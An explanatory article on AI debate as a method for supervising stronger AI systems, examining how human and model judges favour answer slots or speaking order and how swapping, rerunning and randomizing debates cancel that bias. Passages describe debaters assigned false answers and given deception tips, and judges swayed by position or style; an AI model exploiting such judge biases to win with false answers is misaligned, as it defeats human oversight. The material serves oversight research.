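# Swapping sides and randomizing order to cancel the bias of debate judges

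## What is a debate judge, and what does it mean for one to favour a position?

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge reads their arguments and picks an answer. The judge may be a person or a language model, and in experiments it usually has less information or skill than the debaters. Many judges lean towards whichever answer appears first on the page or whichever debater speaks last, which has nothing to do with the arguments themselves. To counter this, experimenters usually hold or judge each debate twice, with the positions swapped the second time, or randomize the order. Whether either method works depends on what the judge favours and how the verdict will be used.

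### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the original game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge decides which agent wins. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent tries to maximize its chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, not compare every possible destination. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, agents trained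 to win should learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as a question to test by experiment.

In the 2018 game, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Most later experiments instead assign a true answer to one debater and a false answer to the other. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gave both debaters a science-fiction story, showed the judge only the passages they quoted, and ran three rounds of speeches. Hiding the rest of the story from the judge stands in for the gap in knowledge between a future AI system and its supervisor. Model judges picked the true answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% when they had no debate to read. Human judges picked it 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

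Debate helps judges less consistently when there is no hidden text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it, while weaker model judges became more accurate in some settings and less accurate in others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped on code and logic problems only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's speeches as claims to check.

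A judge can simply pick an answer or state a confidence in each one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges split 100% between two answers, for example 70 to 30. Their score was the logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Under this rule, the best strategy is to report one's true belief. With a model judge, researchers can measure confidence directly from the probabilities the model assigns to the two answer labels.

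Researchers then use the judge's verdicts for measurement or for training. They can measure how often the judge picks the true answer (its accuracy) or a particular debater's answer (that debater's win rate). They can also turn each verdict into a reward, a number that the debaters learn to increase. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used the judge's confidence in a debater's answer directly as that debater's reward. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one player solves a mathematics problem, the other criticises the solution, and a weaker judge model votes eight times. If six votes go to the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A judge's leaning therefore distorts either the measured rates or the reward from which the debaters learn.

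### One debate, read in two orders

Suppose two debaters argue over whether a fire in a textile mill began in the boiler room or the drying loft. Both have the full inquiry report, but the judge does not. The debater for the boiler room quotes a watchman who saw smoke at the boiler-room door at ten past two. The debater for the loft quotes a repair log, which records that a steam pipe had scorched the loft's floorboards a week earlier. In the second round, the boiler-room debater replies that scorched boards are proof of a hazard but not of a fire. The loft debater replies that the hoist shaft opens beside the boiler-room door, so smoke from the loft would have come out exactly where the watchman saw it. The judge reads the transcript with the boiler-room speech first in each round, and assigns a 73% probability to the fire having started in the boiler room.

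We now give the judge the same four speeches with the loft's speech first in each round. The judge has no memory of the earlier reading and this time puts 60% on the loft, a different verdict on the same arguments.

A *slot* is a place in the debate that either answer could occupy: first or second on the page, label A or label B, opening or closing speaker. *Slot bias* is a judge's tendency to favour a slot whatever answer fills it. The judge of the mill fire has a bias towards the first slot, and it is strong enough to produce a *split verdict*, a pair of judgements, one in each order, that choose different answers. (Such pairs are common enough to matter: among four model judges comparing summaries, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) put their share between 24% and 53%.)

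The slot does not explain the whole result. The boiler room drew 73% from the favoured slot and the loft only 60%, so the judge also has some preference for the boiler room itself. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), a study of model judges comparing written answers, shows how to tell the two preferences apart by moving an answer and checking whether the preference follows it or stays with the slot. Judges in the study also compared an answer with itself, where any result other than a tie can only come from the slot.

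A good judge prefers the better-supported answer in either order, so a preference alone is not a bias. *Content bias* is a judge's tendency to favour an answer, in whichever slot it appears, for what it says or how a debater argues it, beyond what the evidence supports. If a careful reader of the four speeches would find the point about the hoist shaft decisive, then the judge's remaining lean towards the boiler room is content bias, and it might come only from a confident tone and some engineering vocabulary. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, looked for this kind of error in debates about detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches with, for example, more jargon or more padding, sometimes for the side accusing the true culprit and sometimes for the side accusing an innocent suspect. On the whole, human judges shifted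 towards the rewritten side. The study treated who spoke first separately, as part of the structure of the debate.

When a judge sees each pair in only one order, a bias toward a position is easily mistaken for a bias toward certain content. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) looked for judges that favour answers from particular families of models. It estimated that about 88% of one judge's choices simply followed the first position. That judge disagreed with a balanced panel on 58% of comparisons, which could be mistaken for an extreme preference for certain content.

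### What each debater has read

The mill debate was *simultaneous*, meaning that both debaters write at the same time in each round, having read only the speeches from earlier rounds. In a *sequential* debate, the second debater reads the opponent's speech from the same round before writing. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds and prints Alice's speech above Bob's in each. One speech therefore comes first on the page even in a simultaneous debate, where neither debater spoke first.

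In a sequential debate, speaking order is also a slot, and it has more effect than printing order. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that the second speaker gets one more chance to attack. The second speaker also ends on an argument that the opponent can no longer answer. Some of that advantage could remain even with a judge who has no slot bias, because the second speaker had more to work with and may have given better speeches. A high win rate for closing speakers therefore doesn't prove by itself that the judge is biased.

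Irving and colleagues noticed that turn-taking could favour one side. They suggested simultaneous statements as one remedy, though these might make the game noisier or harder to learn. Many experimenters have since used simultaneous statements, but some have combined them with turn-taking. In the human debates of Michael and colleagues, the opening statements were simultaneous, then debater A always wrote before debater B until the judge chose to stop.

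### Log-odds, expectation and variance

Influences on a judge are better added up in log-odds than in percentages. The *log-odds* of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). An undecided judge, at 50%, has log-odds of 0. Log-odds of 1 correspond to 73%, and log-odds of 2 to 88%. Negative values mirror these, so −2 corresponds to 12%. For a model judge that chooses between two labels, the log-odds are the difference between the two labels' log-probabilities.

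On this scale one can write the judge's leaning as a sum. Let q be the preference for the boiler room and b the preference for the first slot. With the boiler room first, the log-odds in favour of the first slot are q + b. With the loft first, they are −q + b, because the preference for the boiler room now counts against the answer in front. Gondara and colleagues wrote the same two equations for their judges' graded verdicts. In the mill debate the two readings gave 73% and 60% to the first slot, or log-odds of 1.0 and 0.4:

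q + b = 1.0

−q + b = 0.4

Adding the equations gives b = 0.7, and subtracting them gives q = 0.3. Without the slot bias, this judge would assign a probability of about 57% to the boiler room. The calculation assumes that the first slot adds the same amount in both orders, which may not be true of real judges.

The scale also explains why the same slot bias can decide one debate and go unnoticed in another. A push of 0.7 moves an undecided judge from 50% to 67%, but moves a judge already at 95% only to about 97%.

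The *expectation* of a quantity is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Its *variance* is the average squared distance from that expectation, which measures how much single results scatter. Suppose the mill verdict scores 1 if the judge picks the boiler room and 0 if the judge picks the loft, and a coin toss decides the order. The score is 1 half of the time and 0 the other half, so its expectation is 0.5 and its variance is 0.25. If the judge instead sees both orders and the two scores are averaged, the result is 0.5 every time, so the expectation is the same but the variance is zero.

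Averaging repeated votes without changing the order makes the reward less noisy but doesn't remove the judge's bias towards a position. If each of eight independent votes has a 75% chance of going to the solver, a single vote has a variance of about 0.19, and the average of all eight has an eighth of that. But if the judge favours the solution because it comes first on the page, that preference affects all eight votes, so the expected reward is as biased as it would be with a single vote.

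### Three things one might want from a verdict

When debates are used to find out which of two models argues better, the comparison can be unfair if one model gets the easier answers or the better slots. To prevent this, Khan and colleagues had the two debaters swap answers and averaged the win rates, and Arnesen and colleagues had each question debated twice, with the sides flipped. Such a comparison can be fair even if the judge is poor. If a judge always picks the first slot, and each debater occupies it equally often, both finish on 50%, which is fair to both but doesn't show who argues better.

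A different aim is to measure a judge's average accuracy over a set of questions. The position of the correct answers then matters. According to Kenton and colleagues (2024), citing private communication, Khan's team always put the correct answer first when they judged in a single order, though they recommended judging in both. A judge that always picked the first slot would score 100% under that arrangement, but 50% if the correct answer came first half of the time. Kenton's team randomized the position instead. They found no significant difference in average accuracy between this and judging both orders, so the measurement was sound even though the judges still had a slot bias.

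The most demanding aim is a correct verdict on one particular question. The mill's insurer has a single fire to settle and no use for an average over a thousand others. This judge blames whichever is presented first, the boiler room or the loft. Choosing the order by coin toss gives a researcher an unbiased estimate of the judge's accuracy, but it leaves the insurer's verdict to chance.

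## What exactly is exchanged, and which effect does each exchange remove?

Suppose the insurer asks the experimenter to repeat the mill debate with the order reversed. The experimenter could print the same speeches in the opposite order, start a new debate in which the loft's side goes first, make the two debaters trade answers, or exchange only the letters A and B. All of these are called swapping, but they remove different effects, and some can leave the judge's slot bias unchanged.

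### Five operations

In a *presentation swap*, the judge sees the same speeches again with the two answers' slots exchanged, as in the second reading of the mill debate. If the verdict changes, the judge is the cause.

A *rerun* is a new debate with the slots exchanged. The debaters write new speeches and may choose different evidence. Two research teams that report judging debates in both orders may have used different methods. For the reverse order, Khan and colleagues reprinted the same speeches, while Kenton and colleagues, in 2024, generated new debates.

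In an *assignment flip*, the two debaters exchange the answers they argue for. The debater who blamed the boiler room must now blame the loft. Both always need new speeches, because a case for blaming the boiler room can't be used to blame the loft.

An experimenter can also exchange only the labels, leaving every speech in place and changing which answer has the letter A. Some model judges favor one letter. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without chat training, always predicted A. In their transcripts, answer A was also listed first, and Debater A's speech came first in every round. Their presentation swap exchanged the letters, the list order and the speech order together, so it balanced a preference based on any of these but couldn't show which one a judge had.

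With *random order*, the judge sees each debate once and a coin toss decides the slots. Khan and colleagues did this with human judges, giving each one a separately generated transcript with the answers in random order. Over many debates, the slot the judge favours helps each answer and each debater about equally often.

### Three effects on one verdict

Across the two readings of the mill debate, the judge favored the boiler room by 0.3 in log-odds and the first slot by 0.7. The 0.3 may reflect a stronger case for the boiler room, a better debater arguing for it, or both.

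To separate them, call the debaters M and N, and let M be the one who argued for the boiler room. Let c be the strength of the boiler room's case compared with the loft's, as this judge sees it. Let s be M's advantage in skill over N, and b the pull of the first slot. Then

log-odds for the boiler room = c ± s ± b

The sign of s is plus when M argues for the boiler room and minus when N does. The sign of b is plus when the boiler room has the first slot and minus when the loft has it.

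Besides the weight of the evidence, c covers everything else that helps the boiler room whoever argues for it and wherever it appears, including any content bias and how easy the debaters find the answer to defend. In their 2025 study of debates about moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, Carro and colleagues asked four models for their own views and found that all four were more persuasive when arguing for the side they already favoured. If M and N both lean towards the boiler room before the debate starts, both will defend it better, and the benefit goes into c.

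So far the experimenter has two equations, c + s + b = 1.0 and c + s − b = −0.4. (The judge's 60% for the loft is −0.4 from the boiler room's point of view.) They fix b and the sum of c and s, but not c and s separately. Suppose the experimenter now flips the assignment, so that N argues for the boiler room, and again has the judge read both orders:

| | Boiler room in first slot | Loft in first slot |
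|---|---|---|
| M argues for the boiler room | 1.0 (73%) | −0.4 (40%) |
| N argues for the boiler room | 0.0 (50%) | −1.4 (20%) |

The average of all four cells is c = −0.2. The rows average 0.3 and −0.7, and half the difference between them is s = 0.5. The columns average 0.5 and −0.9, and half the difference between them is b = 0.7, as before.

After the presentation swap, this judge leaned slightly towards the boiler room, at 57%. With the effect of the debaters' skill also removed, the judge leans slightly towards the loft, at 55%, which means M had been winning with the weaker case.

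Filling all four cells also lets the experimenter check whether the three effects simply add up. Losing the first slot lowered the boiler room's result by 1.4, whether M or N argued for it. If the two drops had differed by more than chance would explain, the effects would not simply add up, and the experimenter should trust the separate estimates less.

The next table starts from the top left cell, where M argues for the boiler room in the first slot. It lists what remains after averaging that reading with the readings each operation adds. The last column shows the result from M's side, which is what matters for ranking debaters.

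| Operation | New speeches? | Left in the log-odds for the boiler room | Left in the log-odds for M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | c + s + b | s + c + b |
| Exchange of labels alone | No | c + s + b, without the letter's share of b | s + c + b, without the letter's share of b |
| Presentation swap | No | c + s | s + c |
| Rerun | Yes | c + s | s + c |
| Assignment flip, answers keep their slots | Yes | c + b | s |
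| Assignment flip, debaters keep their slots | Yes | c | s + b |
| Random order | No | c + s, on average over many debates | s + c, on average over many debates |
| All four cells | Yes | c | s |

The assignment flip needs two rows because when the debaters trade answers, either the debaters or the answers must also trade slots. If the boiler room stays in the first slot, M moves to the second slot with the loft. Each debater has then had each answer and each slot once, so the ranking is fair, but the boiler room has been first both times. If M stays in the first slot instead, the answers trade slots, but the ranking is less fair because M has been first both times. An experimenter who reports only that the debaters "switched sides" hasn't specified which of these two flips was used.

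A well-chosen pair of debates can therefore isolate c or s, but not both. To rank debaters and compare answers fairly from the same data, the experimenter needs all four cells, one for each combination of assignment and order. Averaging the four cells is also safer, because a pair of debates in which both the assignment and the order change gives the right value of c only if the slot matters equally under both assignments. The effects cancel exactly in log-odds, but may cancel only approximately in percentages or bare verdicts.

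### What an assignment flip can and cannot balance

Khan and colleagues needed assignment flips because they wanted to rank debaters without knowing the true answers. Write ω(M, N) for the share of n questions on which the judge picks answer 1 when M argues for answer 1 and N for answer 2:

ω(M, N) = (1/n) Σ 1{the judge picks answer 1 on question i}

The term in braces counts 1 when the judge does so and 0 otherwise. This number depends partly on whether answer 1 was easy to defend. Khan and colleagues therefore averaged M's win rate over the two assignments. In the flipped match N has answer 1, so M wins whenever the judge does not pick it:

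M's balanced win rate = ½ [ω(M, N) + 1 − ω(N, M)]

M counts as more persuasive than N if its balanced win rate, the average of its win rates on the two sides, exceeds one half. Suppose M wins 75% of debates when it argues for answer 1 and N argues for answer 2. When they swap answers, N wins 65%, so M wins 35%. M's balanced rate is (0.75 + 0.35)/2, or 55%. M is therefore slightly more persuasive than N, and the other 20 points of its original 75% came from having the easier side.

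In their experiment, debaters earned higher ratings when they had the true answer, and the gap was widest for the most persuasive ones. A mediocre debater assigned more true answers by chance would therefore have ranked higher. In the tournament, 20 debaters built from four models met in selected pairs on 291 questions, and every pair argued under both answer assignments. The model judge also read each transcript in both orders, so it judged each pairing under all four combinations of assignment and order.

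Khan and colleagues converted the balanced win rates into Elo ratings, which are used in chess. Elo is the log-odds scale in different units, with 100 points equal to about 0.58, so M's advantage of 0.5 over N would be about 87 points. They also calculated ratings that treat each debater as two players, one always given the true answer and the other always given the false one. The gap between those two players' ratings measures the advantage of having the true answer, which the balanced ratings average away.

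That benefit is a nuisance to someone ranking debaters, but it is the reason the insurer holds a debate. Flipping the assignment means that neither debater keeps the easier answer, so it removes c from a comparison of debaters and makes that comparison fair. In a comparison of answers, flipping removes s but leaves c, including any part of c that has nothing to do with the truth. For example, if the judge finds stories about scorched floorboards especially persuasive, the loft benefits whether M or N tells them.

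In *self-play*, where both debaters are the same model, there is no difference in skill to remove. An assignment flip only changes which copy argues for which answer. The speeches will differ by chance, but the expected verdict stays the same. Khan and colleagues used self-play to measure judge accuracy partly because neither debater can win with a false answer by being more skilled than its opponent.

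Self-play equalizes skill only if the two copies have the same instructions. When Khan and colleagues gave the debater with the false answer tips on deception, the judge's accuracy went up, mostly because that debater now tended to admit that its answer was wrong. If a model always conceded when it had the false answer, the judge would be perfectly accurate, but the result would not be useful evidence about debate. Even with identical instructions, their debaters conceded more often on the false side. Swapping the assignments cannot cancel this weakness, because it affects whichever copy has the false answer, so it is part of c.

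### When the same speeches can be reordered

A presentation swap takes less work than a rerun and rules out more alternative explanations, but the reordered transcript has to make sense. It usually does in a simultaneous debate, because each speech responds only to earlier rounds and either speech in a round can come first.

The wording can still cause trouble, because if a debater writes "as Alice admitted in her last speech", the name and pronoun may be wrong after the swap. Khan and colleagues prevented this by leaving the letters A and B, and the opponent's name, out of the debaters' prompts. Each debater also saw a transcript with its own speeches first, so it didn't know which slot the judge would see it in. The letters appeared only in the judge's copy, where Debater A always argued for answer A.

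This method did not work for their interactive debates, where the judge could ask questions after each round. Human judges often address a debater by name or by letter, so the debaters' prompts had to include both. A judge's questions may also depend on which speech came first, so reordering the transcript afterwards could leave the debaters answering questions that a judge who had read the speeches in the other order would not have asked. Khan and colleagues ran these debates twice, swapping the debaters' positions the second time.

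Human judges also remember what they have read, so someone who reads the mill debate a second time already knows about the hoist shaft. A model judge can read it again as if it were new. Khan and colleagues never gave a human judge two questions about the same story, so no one judged the same debate twice. Researchers who use human judges usually show the two orders to different people. That can balance the average, but the difference between the two verdicts then includes any difference between the two readers.

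### Why sequential debates need a rerun

In a sequential debate, the second speaker answers a speech from the same round. Suppose the boiler-room debater opens by citing the watchman who saw smoke at the door, and the loft debater replies that the smoke could have come down the hoist shaft. If the experimenter prints the loft debater's speech first, the judge reads the reply before the speech it answers.

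Exchanging the slots requires holding the debate again with the loft debater speaking first. That debater can no longer wait for the other side to bring up the watchman, and may start with the scorched floorboards instead. The boiler-room debater now speaks second and, when the hoist shaft comes up, may find a line in the inquiry report saying that the shaft's doors were shut that night. The judge of the second debate therefore hears different evidence as well as a different order.

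In a sequential debate, b combines the judge's slot bias with the second speaker's real advantage of having heard the opponent. Averaging the debate with a rerun in which the debaters swap speaking order cancels both effects, to the extent that they stay constant. But the gap between the two verdicts doesn't show how much of b was the judge's bias. Chance differences between the two sets of speeches also add noise, which a presentation swap avoids by reusing the same speeches.

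Carro and colleagues used both formats in their 2025 study, with four debater models (six pairings), 145 questions and Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In the simultaneous format, each pairing debated each question under both assignments, and the judge read every transcript in both orders. That took 12 debates per question and gave 24 verdicts, enough to fill all four cells for every pairing. In the sequential format, they couldn't reorder the speeches, so 12 debates gave only 12 verdicts. They instead reversed who opened the debate, which they called a pseudo-swap. Filling the missing cells would have taken another 12 debates per question.

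The sequential debates favoured the second speaker. Each pairing produced 290 debates, so if the judge had no leaning and the slots were evenly matched, the second speaker would win about 145. Chance alone would rarely push that number above about 162 (56%). The second speaker won far more than that in five of the six pairings, all except o3, the strongest debater, against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The size of this advantage is hard to estimate because speaking order was partly linked to which answer a debater defended. Before each sequential debate, the opener chose its answer. Its instructions described a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's own view, and openers often abandoned that view to please the judge, although the real judge had no such outlook. The second speaker got the remaining answer, which was often the one the opener had preferred when nobody was judging.

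When both models made the same choice, reversing the opener exchanged the debaters but left the same answer in the opening slot. In the table's terms, this is an assignment flip in which the answers keep their slots, and it leaves c + b. Some of the opener's disadvantage may therefore have come from having a weaker answer. The answers mattered to this judge, who picked the same one in about 86% of the sequential verdicts on a given question. Having each debater argue both sides and open at least once balances the debaters across the slots but not the answers, although Carro and colleagues argued that it ruled out any effect of assignment.

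Their ranking of the debaters was less vulnerable to the problem because the models took turns speaking first. In sequential debates, o3 had a rating of 108 and Claude Sonnet 4 had a rating of 6, close to their ratings of 111 and 13 in simultaneous debates. Only the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, swapped ranks.

### Does speaking second help or hurt?

Kenton and colleagues compared the same two formats in 2024 and found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between simultaneous and sequential turns. They took this as a sign that the second speaker's potential advantage was unimportant, but they did not compare how often the second speaker won.

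A judge can strongly favour one speaking slot and still lose little accuracy on average. Suppose two equally skilled debaters argue over questions on which the true answer has a lead of 1.0 in log-odds. An unbiased judge would pick it 73% of the time. If the judge also favours the second speaker by 0.7 in log-odds, the judge picks the true answer 85% of the time when it comes second and 57% when it comes first. With each order used in half of the debates, accuracy falls by only two points, to 71%, but second speakers win 64% of their debates. Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions from each of nine tasks, 1,152 in all, and an experiment of that size could easily miss a two-point difference. Their result is reassuring for anyone measuring average accuracy with balanced positions, but much less so for a single debate or for a debater who always has to open.

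In some group discussions, the first speaker has the advantage. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one discuss 798 multiple-choice questions, using ten combinations of models. The three spoke in turn for four rounds and then chose an answer by majority vote. The researchers ran every discussion twice, with the stronger model speaking first in one run and last in the other. To measure influence, they took the questions on which the stronger model and the weaker ones had disagreed beforehand and counted how often the group chose each side's original answer. The stronger model had substantially less influence when it spoke last, and the group was less accurate.

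In this kind of discussion, there is no separate judge. The participants are also the voters, and they can change their minds as they go, so an early speech can win over the others before they have spoken. In a debate with assigned answers, the opponent has to disagree to the end, and only the judge can be persuaded. The discussion can therefore favor the first speaker while the debate favors the second, and neither result reliably predicts the other.

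Xu and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who took viewpoints that agents had written independently and changed only where each one appeared in the text. The later viewpoints had more influence. Moving finished text and changing who speaks first can evidently have opposite effects, even in broadly similar discussions, so the effect measured with a presentation swap may not match the effect of a rerun.

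### How two designs from 2026 handle the problem

In their 2026 study of human and model judges, Carro and colleagues avoided sequential debates, citing their earlier finding about second speakers. They generated simultaneous debates on 100 subtopics and swapped the order of the two sides' speeches within each round, which gave 200 transcripts. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, so they did not differ in skill and the study needed no assignment flip. Each human participant judged only one debate, while the panels of model judges saw both orders.

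These panels also had an order problem, because the judges read one another's comments before giving a final verdict. Carro and colleagues addressed it within a single transcript by printing the judges' first comments in one order and their second comments in reverse, so that every judge had the same average position. This cancels the effect of order only if a given position has the same influence in both rounds. If the last comment carries extra weight, the judge who makes it still has an advantage.

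Some protocols have no matching roles to swap. In the proposer-critic debates of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a proposer writes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic decides whether to agree with it. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. The critic has no rival solution to defend, and if it agrees, both can win or both can lose.

Once both debaters have taken a position, they write their speeches simultaneously, so an experimenter could still print the critic's speech above the proposer's. That would balance a preference for whichever speech comes first. It would not correct for a judge's tendency to believe proposers, because moving a speech doesn't change the debater's role. The debaters can't simply trade roles either, because the critic would then write its own solution and the judge would be ruling on a different question.

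The study instead tracked the judge's errors in each direction. It scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well they identify correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge could not score well by always giving the same verdict. When only the proposer spoke, judges agreed too readily. In the three model pairings where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points when the critic was present, and the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed roughly the same.

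## When does averaging the two orders cancel the bias?

A judge who reads the same speeches in both orders gives two verdicts, which the experimenter has to combine into one result. The mill judge's two probabilities for the boiler room, 73% and 40%, average 56.5%. Averaging their log-odds instead gives 57.4%.

The two methods give nearly the same result because this judge's slot bias is moderate. With a stronger bias, their results differ more. Averaging percentages always treats the two slots alike. Averaging log-odds can recover the verdict the judge would have reached without the bias, but only if the bias acts in a particular way.

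### A score that favours neither slot

Call the two answers X and Y. Let J(X, Y) be the probability that the judge gives to X when X has the first slot. J(Y, X) is then the probability for Y when Y has the first slot, so X gets 1 − J(Y, X) in that reading. The *balanced score* of X is the average of its two probabilities:

m(X, Y) = ½ [J(X, Y) + 1 − J(Y, X)]

Exchanging the letters gives the balanced score of Y:

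m(Y, X) = ½ [J(Y, X) + 1 − J(X, Y)]

When we add the two lines, each J appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the ones remain:

m(X, Y) + m(Y, X) = ½ (1 + 1) = 1

So X's averaged score is the same whichever answer the experimenter lists first, and any gain for X is an equal loss for Y. This isn't true of single readings. The mill judge's two probabilities for the first slot, 73% and 60%, add up to 133%, and the extra 33 points come from the judge's bias toward that slot.

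The proof doesn't restrict the form of the bias. The J terms cancel even if the first slot helps a lot on hard questions and not at all on easy ones, or if the judge reads one speech closely and skims the other. They also cancel if the judge gives only a *hard verdict*, a choice with no probability attached, so J is 1 or 0 (or ½ for a tie).

The identity holds whatever the quality of the judge, because it describes only the averaging. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge that prefers X to Y in one order also prefers X in the other. They checked three models on 1,120 pairs of answers. Llama3-8B-Instruct failed on 76% of the pairs, Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 44% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25%, although some of these failures may be ordinary randomness. Balanced scores computed from the Llama model's verdicts would still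 add up to 1 on every pair, just as they would for a perfectly consistent judge.

If a judge always picks the first slot, J is 1 in both orders, so the balanced score is ½ (1 + 1 − 1), or one half, on every question. The GPT-4 base model that Khan and colleagues tried in 2024 behaved like this. So did DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B in *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to rank models from the verdicts of biased judges. When it saw the same two responses in both orders, it chose whichever came first more than 99% of the time.

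### The same judge without the slot bias

To get more than fairness, one has to assume something about how the bias works. The simplest assumption is the one behind the earlier equations for the mill debate, that the slot adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Let d be the log-odds that this judge would give X if slots made no difference, and let b be the pull of the first slot. The log-odds for X are then d + b when X comes first and d − b when X comes second. Their average is

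½ [(d + b) + (d − b)] = d

The bias disappears, however large it is. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for combining human and model judgements, proves that a single order can't separate d from b because it reveals only their sum.

Averaging probabilities gives a different result. Suppose d = 1 and b = 2. An unbiased judge would give X a probability of 73.1%. The biased judge has log-odds of 3 in one order and −1 in the other, which correspond to probabilities of 95.3% and 26.9%. Their average is 61.1%, so X is still ahead, but its margin above 50% is less than half of what the unbiased judge would give.

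The loss occurs because a push of 2 in X's favour raises the 73% by only 22 points, while the same push against X lowers it by 46. In the next table, d stays at 1 and the slot bias increases.

| Slot bias b | X in first slot | X in second slot | Average of the probabilities | Average of the log-odds, as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 0.7 | 84.6% | 57.4% | 71.0% | 73.1% |
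| 2 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 61.1% | 73.1% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 4.7% | 52.0% | 73.1% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 0.7% | 50.3% | 73.1% |

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, another method for correcting model judges, prove the general result. Under the additive assumption, the averaged probability is always on the same side of one half as the unbiased one, and always closer to one half unless b or d is zero. They also work out how much closer. Let u be the unbiased judge's probability for X minus its probability for Y, which is 0.462 in the example. Let t be the lead that the first slot would have between two equally good answers. With b = 2 the judge would split them 88.1% to 11.9%, so t is 0.762. X's lead over Y in the two orders is then

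(u + t)/(1 + ut) and (u − t)/(1 − ut)

and the average of these is

u × (1 − t²)/(1 − u²t²)

The factor after u is the share of the lead that survives. In the example it is about 0.48, so a lead of 46 points becomes one of 22. (The lead over Y is twice the lead over 50%, which falls from 23 points to 11.)

The 61.1% figure correctly gives the chance that the judge picks X when a coin toss decides the order, provided the judge picks each answer as often as its stated probability implies. It is wrong only as a measure of how convincing the judge finds X.

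### What the shrinkage affects

If the experimenter only wants to know which answer the judge prefers, the shrinkage is harmless and can even be useful. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system that issues a model judge's verdict only when the judge is sure enough. The system averages the two probabilities and treats a result near one half as a sign of uncertainty, so it tends to abstain when the judge contradicts itself after the order changes. The paper tested four judge models on three sets of human preferences. In all twelve comparisons, the averaged probability was better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones than a record of whether the two verdicts agreed.

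However, an averaged probability doesn't distinguish slot bias from a weak case. An average of 61.1% could come from this judge, with d = 1 and b = 2, or from a judge with no slot bias that finds the case for X weak, with d = 0.45. Someone who wants to know how strong the arguments were needs the separate readings from the two orders.

The shrinkage also makes biased judges look less sensitive to quality than they are. In the OSCAR study, Liu and colleagues define a judge's sensitivity as how steeply its log-odds rise with the difference in quality between two responses. They show that when both orders are averaged, a model with no term for slot bias underestimates sensitivity. Between nearly equal responses, the estimate is about 1 − t² times the true value, or 42% of it for a judge with b = 2.

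They checked this on real judgements by fitting sensitivities to the averaged scores and comparing them with fits that included the slot. Across 15 judges, the median sensitivity from averaged scores was 93% of that from the fits with the slot, so most judges lost little, but the ratio was 71% for gemma-3n-E4B and 54% for Llama-4-Scout. By the 1 − t² formula, 54% corresponds to a slot bias of about 1.65, so the b = 2 of the worked example is large but plausible. An experimenter who uses averaged scores to drop the least sensitive judges from a panel could lose one that evaluates the arguments well but favours one slot.

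Averaging the two orders causes a related problem for debater ratings. Suppose a strong debater leads a middling one by 1.0 in log-odds, and the middling debater leads a weak one by 1.0. The strong debater should then lead the weak one by 2.0. With b = 2, the stronger debater's averaged probability of winning is 61.1% in each of the first two pairings and 74.1% when the strong debater faces the weak one. These probabilities correspond to log-odds leads of 0.45, 0.45 and 1.05, or 78, 78 and 183 Elo points. The first two leads add up to only 156 points, so no set of ratings can reproduce all three results.

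Cai and colleagues prove that this mismatch arises for almost any set of strengths once the comparisons include a triangle and the judge has a slot bias. They add that the best-fitting ratings may still come close. Here the debaters are still ranked correctly, but the distances between their ratings become unreliable.

### Home advantage and forced choices

Statisticians had an equation for this kind of bias long before there were model judges. In the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies Elo ratings, each competitor has a strength, and the log-odds of a win are the difference between the two strengths. The basic model leaves out advantages such as playing at home in sport or moving first in chess. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) recounts that Davidson and Beaver added a term for these order effects in 1977. In their model, a competitor's log-odds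 of winning are d + b when it has the advantage and d − b when its opponent does, where d is its strength minus its opponent's and b is the size of the advantage.

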